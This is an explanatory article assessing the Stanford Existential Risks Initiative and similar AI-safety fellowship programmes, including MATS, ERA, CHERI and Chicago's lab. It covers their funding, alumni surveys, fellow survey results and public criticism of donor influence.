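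Kidd said that MATS never took money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange. But a month before FTX collapsed, MATS suggested FTX's charitable fund to the third cohort as a place to apply for grants after the programme.

### MATS today

MATS has grown substantially since it left SERI. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and more than 220 research papers. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 (roughly one in 18) received offers, compared with one in seven in summer 2023.

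Fellows, as MATS now calls its scholars, work in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks. They get housing, a research manager and a budget for computing power. The programme has added subjects well outside alignment theory, including biosecurity and founding new organisations. MATS (2026) announced its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year. The extension has also grown, to about 80 fellows every six months according to MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement.

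MATS says that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It had earlier put the share at about 80%, in one case counting only alumni who finished before 2025. The newest alumni have had less time to find jobs, which could explain the difference. MATS does not explain alongside the 75% figure how it calculated the share or exactly which jobs it counts. The employers it lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and some jobs at AI companies have much more to do with safety than others.

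The surveys behind such claims have clearer methods. MATS (2024) surveyed alumni of the first four cohorts, which ran under SERI's name, and got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The 29% figure is harder to interpret, because independent research can mean a funded project or a gap between jobs.

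A response rate of 46% means there were about 157 alumni. Around 56 of them, or 78% of respondents, said they were doing alignment work. If none of the others were, the true share would be 36%. That is surely too low, but 78% is probably too high, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it.

MATS also asked about work on making AI more capable, which many people in the field think adds to the danger. One of the 72 reported doing it. MATS later disclosed that two more alumni had reported such work too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one of them described the job as also being alignment work.

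A 2025 survey drew 123 replies from a much larger group of alumni. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), which analysed the results for a review of MATS's selection process, warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treated the answers as an upper bound. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three answers are partly about being known and trusted in the field, and a programme can help its members get hired in this way without adding as many researchers to the field as it places.

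### How much credit belongs to the Stanford grants

None of the money for SERI's own programmes appears to have paid for MATS, which had its own grants from the first trial. The Stanford grants funded the organisation where Zhang and Warlop gained experience of running programmes. MATS, then new and unknown, could also use the name of a university initiative. Both probably helped MATS to start when it did. But MATS also needed scholars for the pilot, who came from the Cambridge course, and a mentor, who came from a research institute in Berkeley.

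It is hard to know whether someone else would have started a similar programme. Kidd recalled that money was plentiful in the summer of 2022 and that many field-building projects began around then, so another group might well have tried. He also said that few of those projects survived. MATS's survival had a lot to do with how he and Smith ran it after the founders left and they took over.

Most of MATS's growth came after its first four cohorts, whose roughly 157 alumni are about a quarter of the 631 people who have now taken part. Later cohorts had much larger grants. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, although the site marks the entry as having failed its source check. If the figure is right, that one grant was more than three times everything Open Philanthropy gave MATS while the program was tied to SERI. Other donors included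 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantors and the Foresight Institute.

It is also unclear how much MATS itself changed what its scholars did, and Kidd said in his interview that the counterfactuals are still hard to see, even after years of study. He has argued that without such a programme, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. The summer 2023 scholars mostly said they would have worked at a technology company, or studied or done research independently. Of the 17 who compared that summer with their alternative, nine said they would have spent the time "somewhat less usefully" and eight "much less usefully". Only 17 of the 60 scholars made this comparison, and people who have just enjoyed a programme are not the best judges of what they would have done without it.

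The strongest claims about the SERI period's impact concern two organisations whose founders were in the third cohort. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders got to know and trust each other there. The founder of Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

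Timaeus also shows how several funders can take credit for the same success. It got its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023 through Manifund, a platform that lets chosen individuals give away donors' money. Hubinger and Kidd were two of the four people who made the grants. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that this one grant more than repays everything Manifund has spent on such grants. MATS also lists Timaeus among its successes, and a supporter of SERI could do the same because MATS started there. Manifund, MATS and SERI may each have been necessary, but adding up their claims would count Timaeus three times.

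## Which universities followed SERI, and whether the fellowships worked

Founders Pledge thought other leading universities might copy SERI if it did well, because administrators at prestigious universities look to their peers when deciding which new initiatives to fund. In 2021 Jeyapragasan wrote that SERI had already inspired an initiative at Cambridge, and that another was coming at Harvard and MIT that year. Neither source was neutral, since Jeyapragasan was describing his own work to encourage other student organisers, and Founders Pledge disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it several unrelated grants.

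Similar programmes did start at Cambridge, in Switzerland and at the University of Chicago. There is much less evidence of the one planned at Harvard and MIT. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article, lists Harvard and MIT among about 20 campuses with new AI safety clubs. But those clubs taught machine learning and helped students find jobs, and nothing clearly connects them to the plan Jeyapragasan mentioned.

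### Cambridge

Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021, the month of SERI's first conference. CERI's main programme, like SERI's, was a paid summer fellowship in which students did research with a mentor. Their organisers probably knew of each other from the start, since SERI ran its biosecurity reading group with Cambridge.

Nandini Shiralkar's later account of CERI's history, *Announcing ERA* (2022), does not credit SERI, though. It mentions SERI only in a list of confusingly similar names: CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. Cambridge also had its own expertise. According to *About us*, the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) hired its first postdoctoral researchers in September 2015, more than four years before SERI existed. Several CSER researchers mentored CERI's fellows. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes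 a project by Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could otherwise use to help recreate a virus such as smallpox.

In December 2022 Shiralkar moved the fellowship from CERI to a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). She wanted a clearer name and the freedom to run the programme in other cities. She kept the word "Cambridge" in the fellowship's title, though one reader thought she was giving up its prestige. Founders Pledge had seen the same kind of prestige as an asset at Stanford.

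ERA had 31 fellows in summer 2023, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023). The speakers included Edwards and Gottemoeller, who had also taken part in SERI's events. By January 2024 the fellowship covered only AI. CERI continued as a student group, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses* lists $50,006 for it in December 2023.

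Three Open Philanthropy grants for the fellowship total $2.35 million, almost exactly what it recommended for all of SERI's own programmes up to mid-2022. It recommended $509,543 in March 2022 and gave $822,620 for 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)*. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* lists another $1,015,101 for 2024.

### Switzerland

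The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) came from an effective altruism group, not a university. Naomi Nederlof of EA Geneva planned a six-week summer programme for up to ten students in 2021, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $34,064 for it. Gooen, who wrote up the grant in an EA Funds report, was unsure how many promising students in Switzerland would not otherwise attend SERI or another competitive programme. He also thought it "could be terrific" if others could repeat this kind of programme wherever effective altruism was strong.

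Demand was higher than expected. Other summer programmes ran out of room and referred students to CHERI, and the fund paid $11,094 for four more places. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues gave two reasons for the extra grant: Oxford had cancelled its programme that year, and it would be unhealthy to pay some students in a group and not others.

CHERI is the most likely case of direct copying, because its statement of purpose closely resembles SERI's. SERI aimed to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work". CHERI's version, in the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, adds "researchers" to the students and professors, then continues in the same words. Both also include "skill, knowledge development" and a network or networking. Two groups are unlikely to have written that independently, but Nederlof is not known to have said that SERI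 was her model.

Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants to CHERI, totalling $286,500. *Announcing the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) 2023* (2023) describes that year's fellowship as an eight-week programme in Geneva with a particular focus on governance. A year later, CHERI had changed its name to Pivotal Research and moved to London. *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* (2024) advertised nine weeks of research on AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity.

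### Chicago

Chicago's programme began as the Chicago School of Existential Risk and is now the Existential Risk Laboratory. In 2022 it advertised only to the university's own students, as SERI had in 2020. About two-thirds of its fellows that summer were new to effective altruism or existential risk.

Open Philanthropy first supported the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory fellowship in June 2022. It recommended $285,000 in 2023 and $301,800 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)* and *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2024)*. The 2025 support was a pair of grants for $380,800, one to the university and one to BERI. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* says the money came from a call for work on risks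 from "transformative AI", although the fellows could choose other subjects.

This is the closest match to what Founders Pledge predicted, since the university itself received most of the money. Like SERI, it used both a university and BERI. But it has the least evidence of copying. Its organisers are not known to have credited SERI, and summer fellowships with mentors are common enough that they could have got the idea elsewhere.

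### Copying or a common funder

Open Philanthropy funded all four programmes, and a preference for a certain kind of project may explain some of their similarity, but probably not all of it. CERI ran a fellowship in 2021, before Open Philanthropy's first known grant to it, and CHERI began with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have expanded these programmes rather than started them.

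The prospect of money may still have mattered. Jeyapragasan told student organisers in 2021 that plenty of funding was available for this kind of work, and anyone starting a fellowship that year could see that Open Philanthropy had just given SERI $1.5 million. The fund that started CHERI also wasn't fully separate from Open Philanthropy, since the fund's chair worked there.

Effective altruism is probably a better explanation than a single model or funder. Its student groups constantly copied each other. Jeyapragasan based his group's introductory course on a Harvard syllabus, used a careers worksheet nearly identical to London's, and planned retreats from Yale's notes. In a movement like that, people borrow without giving credit, so the founders' silence about SERI is only weak evidence that they didn't borrow from it. SERI was also not the first of its kind, since Oxford's summer programme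 came before SERI's and BERI was using the words "Existential Risk Initiative" by 2017.

SERI was therefore one of several influences. Its influence was clearest in Switzerland and plausible at Cambridge. The prediction about administrators was mostly wrong. Students and movement organisers started the programmes in Cambridge and Switzerland, and both of the fellowships that grew out of them dropped the "ERI" name.

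### What the 2022 fellows reported

SERI, CHERI and CERI jointly surveyed their fellows in summer 2022, and the results came out that September. Because the three programmes were similar but not identical, their organisers hoped to learn which differences mattered.

| | SERI | CHERI | CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Applications | About 325 | About 80 | About 650 |
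| Fellows | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Share accepted | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Format | 12 in person, 21 remote | Mostly part in person | Living and working together in Cambridge |
| Pay | $7,500 | About $6,000 | About $7,060 |

SERI paid its 33 fellows stipends of $7,500 each, a total of $247,500 out of the $400,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for that summer. It also paid for travel and housing for fellows who came in person.

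Fellows filled in separate questionnaires at the start, middle and end. Of the 78 fellows, 68 completed at least one and 50 completed the last. To keep the answers anonymous, each fellow made up a personal code. Many either skipped a round or failed to reproduce their code, so the author could compare start and end answers for only 25 people. Another four sets of answers were lost because two pairs of fellows chose the same code.

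On the most important question, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was already about 0.8 at the start and did not measurably rise. CHERI's fellows began about one standard deviation lower than the others, and their estimates changed more. Four of them became much less likely to pursue such a career, though the largest increase was also at CHERI.

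These programmes were supposed to bring people into the field, but most of their fellows had already decided to join it. There was little room to rise above 0.8, though a fellowship could still have helped committed people get started, which is different from persuading them. Nederlof said CHERI had chosen some applicants who knew less about existential risk because it thought it could make more difference to them. In a separate survey, Chicago's organiser found that newcomers became much more convinced that the work was important, and many said for the first time that they intended to do it. These were intentions stated at the end of a summer, but they suggest that a fellowship changes more minds when it admits people who are still undecided.

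The most common alternatives to the fellowship were an internship outside the field, independent study or research, nothing career-related, and another job in effective altruism. Afterwards, fellows most commonly planned to do research (often a PhD), work on technical AI alignment or build the movement. They ranked AI as the greatest existential risk by a wide margin both before and after the fellowship, while climate change fell in their rankings over the summer.

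The programmes also differed in several other ways:

- **Enjoyment:** Fellows generally rated their summer at 8 or 9 out of 10. CERI's average was about a point above the other two, possibly because its fellows lived together.
- **Project ideas:** Nearly every SERI fellow gave themselves less than half the credit for their project idea, while most CERI fellows gave themselves more than half.
- **Mentors:** SERI and CERI had more than their share of fellows who gave their mentor top marks for both usefulness and friendliness. CHERI's averages were slightly lower.
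- **Women:** Women made up between 14% and 30% of respondents, depending on the programme. CERI did best and SERI worst.
- **Lost time:** One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours to organisational problems, and three at CHERI reported between 30 and 100.

Working remotely mattered more than most of these. A remote fellow finished with about four people they would be comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about ten for other fellows, and expected to keep in touch with two fellows instead of five. Fellows named networking as one of the most valuable parts of the programme. Almost two-thirds of SERI's fellows were remote. CHERI's mix of remote and in-person work seemed to give fellows most of the benefit of being together all summer.

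The author disclosed that he had helped design CERI's application process. He also pointed out mistakes in the questions. The lowest rating for a mentor's usefulness was labelled "not very useful", which was too mild and may have distorted the scores, and nobody asked participants about their career plans again at the end. Because each programme had so few people, he advised caution about the results, especially the differences between men and women.

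### Why better researchers might feel no more confident

On average, fellows rated the improvement in their research skills at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as much as in an academic internship of the same length. Fellows also named learning to do research as one of the best parts of the fellowship. But on average, they rated themselves about as comfortable taking on a research project of a year or more at the end of the programme as at the start. A reader found this surprising and asked whether most fellows had already been comfortable.

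The author thought that might be part of it, and offered two broader explanations. Fellows may have become better at research while also discovering how hard it is, so they gained skill but not confidence. Or they may not have improved much, and said they had because they wanted the summer to have been worthwhile. In that case, the 5.7 would reflect a low opinion of academic internships, or a guess by people who had never done one.

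The average also hides individual changes. Many fellows became slightly more comfortable and a few became much less so. If eight fellows go up by one point and two go down by four, the average stays the same. This partly explains the puzzle, but it doesn't show whether anyone became a better researcher. Although these were research fellowships, comfort with starting an organisation or running a large event rose more than comfort with research in every programme. Young people may just become a little more confident about everything over a summer.

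Self-reports cannot show which explanation is right, because a fellow who improved and raised their standards would report a useful summer and unchanged confidence, and so would one who learned little but enjoyed the summer. The figure of 5.7 is also very close to 5.5, the midpoint of a 1-to-10 scale, and people without a strong opinion tend to answer near the middle.

The author suggested asking mentors, or finding another measure that did not depend on the fellows' own opinions. For example, experts could grade research proposals from the start and end of the summer without knowing which were which. A comparison group would help even more, because students improve over a summer anyway. CERI turned away more than 600 applicants, some of whom must have nearly got in. Following those applicants for a few years would have shown much more about the value of a place than surveying the fellows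 again.

### Objections to SERI and its funding

An early critic on the EA Forum objected that SERI treated existential and global catastrophic risks as the same thing. A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe. If progress stopped for good far below what was possible, that could be an existential catastrophe even with no sudden disaster. The critic otherwise liked SERI and expected it to do valuable work. SERI doesn't appear to have replied, but the confusion probably did little harm, since SERI's advice to summer applicants asked them to concentrate on the worst outcomes.

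A more serious problem, as Founders Pledge had admitted, is that SERI's results would be slow to appear and hard to measure. Nobody could do much about that in 2021, but the first fellows finished in 2020, and many must have started careers by now. MATS has published surveys of its alumni, but there is no known comparable study of SERI's.

The most public criticism was that a rich donor and a movement's student organisers were deciding what a university worried about. Nitasha Tiku made the case in a July 2023 Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI", and that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics thought talk of extinction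 drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending.

Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied in the EA Forum discussion of *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He said the half billion dollars was roughly everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI in eight years, counting its spending on effective altruism and existential risk. He said less than 5% went to student groups, courses and the like, which would be under $25 million. The $80,000 was for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most grants were far smaller. One organiser's typical group budget was about $7,500 a year, mostly for food, books and a retreat.

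Gertler's correction matters because the article implied that the whole sum went on recruiting. Tiku's statement that Luby and Edwards received more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI is also slightly inaccurate, because most of that money came eight months after the launch, and the course existed before any of it arrived.

On the conflict with present-day harms, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson Mike Levine said that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, and that both it and the larger danger came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. Gertler compared the issue to climate change, where concern about future sea levels does not distract people from today's storms. This is a fair answer about the ideas but less so about students' time, since a student who spends a summer on rogue AI is not spending it on mortgage algorithms.

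The evidence about student organisers is stronger than the evidence about the donor. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start the Stanford AI Alignment group with SERI's sponsorship, published a plan to recruit many students and "funnel" the most promising towards the field. To protect the group's reputation, he planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who didn't share its concerns. His email advertising a student-led seminar for course credit offered free bubble tea and did not mention effective altruism. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses by July 2023. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. None of this was sinister, but a group that doesn't reach out to the professors most likely to disagree with it is missing a useful check on its ideas.

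Edwards made much the same point, although his own programme depended on Open Philanthropy. He liked how readable the movement's online forums were and saw that authors revised their work after comments, but he called the forums an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about AI destroying humanity. In 2023 he still considered climate change a bigger threat. Luby was more persuaded, though he said no one had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. He had reordered his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks.

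One of SERI's two directors was free to say this to a national newspaper, which suggests that Open Philanthropy did not control SERI's opinions. It is more likely to have influenced which subjects grew. Climate change was the most popular subject among applicants in 2020, but by 2022 the fellows of all three programmes put AI far ahead. Fellows already held that view when they arrived, so the programmes must have attracted or selected people who were worried about AI. By 2023 Edwards thought the subject deserved a place at Stanford, and he welcomed a new course that a postdoctoral fellow would teach as "a regular Stanford class", not one run by students.

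The accusation has since grown much larger and moved away from universities. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" with money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Coefficient Giving declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the same charge in April 2026. Open Philanthropy's $2.37 million for SERI's own programmes equals about a quarter of one percent of Sacks's figure.
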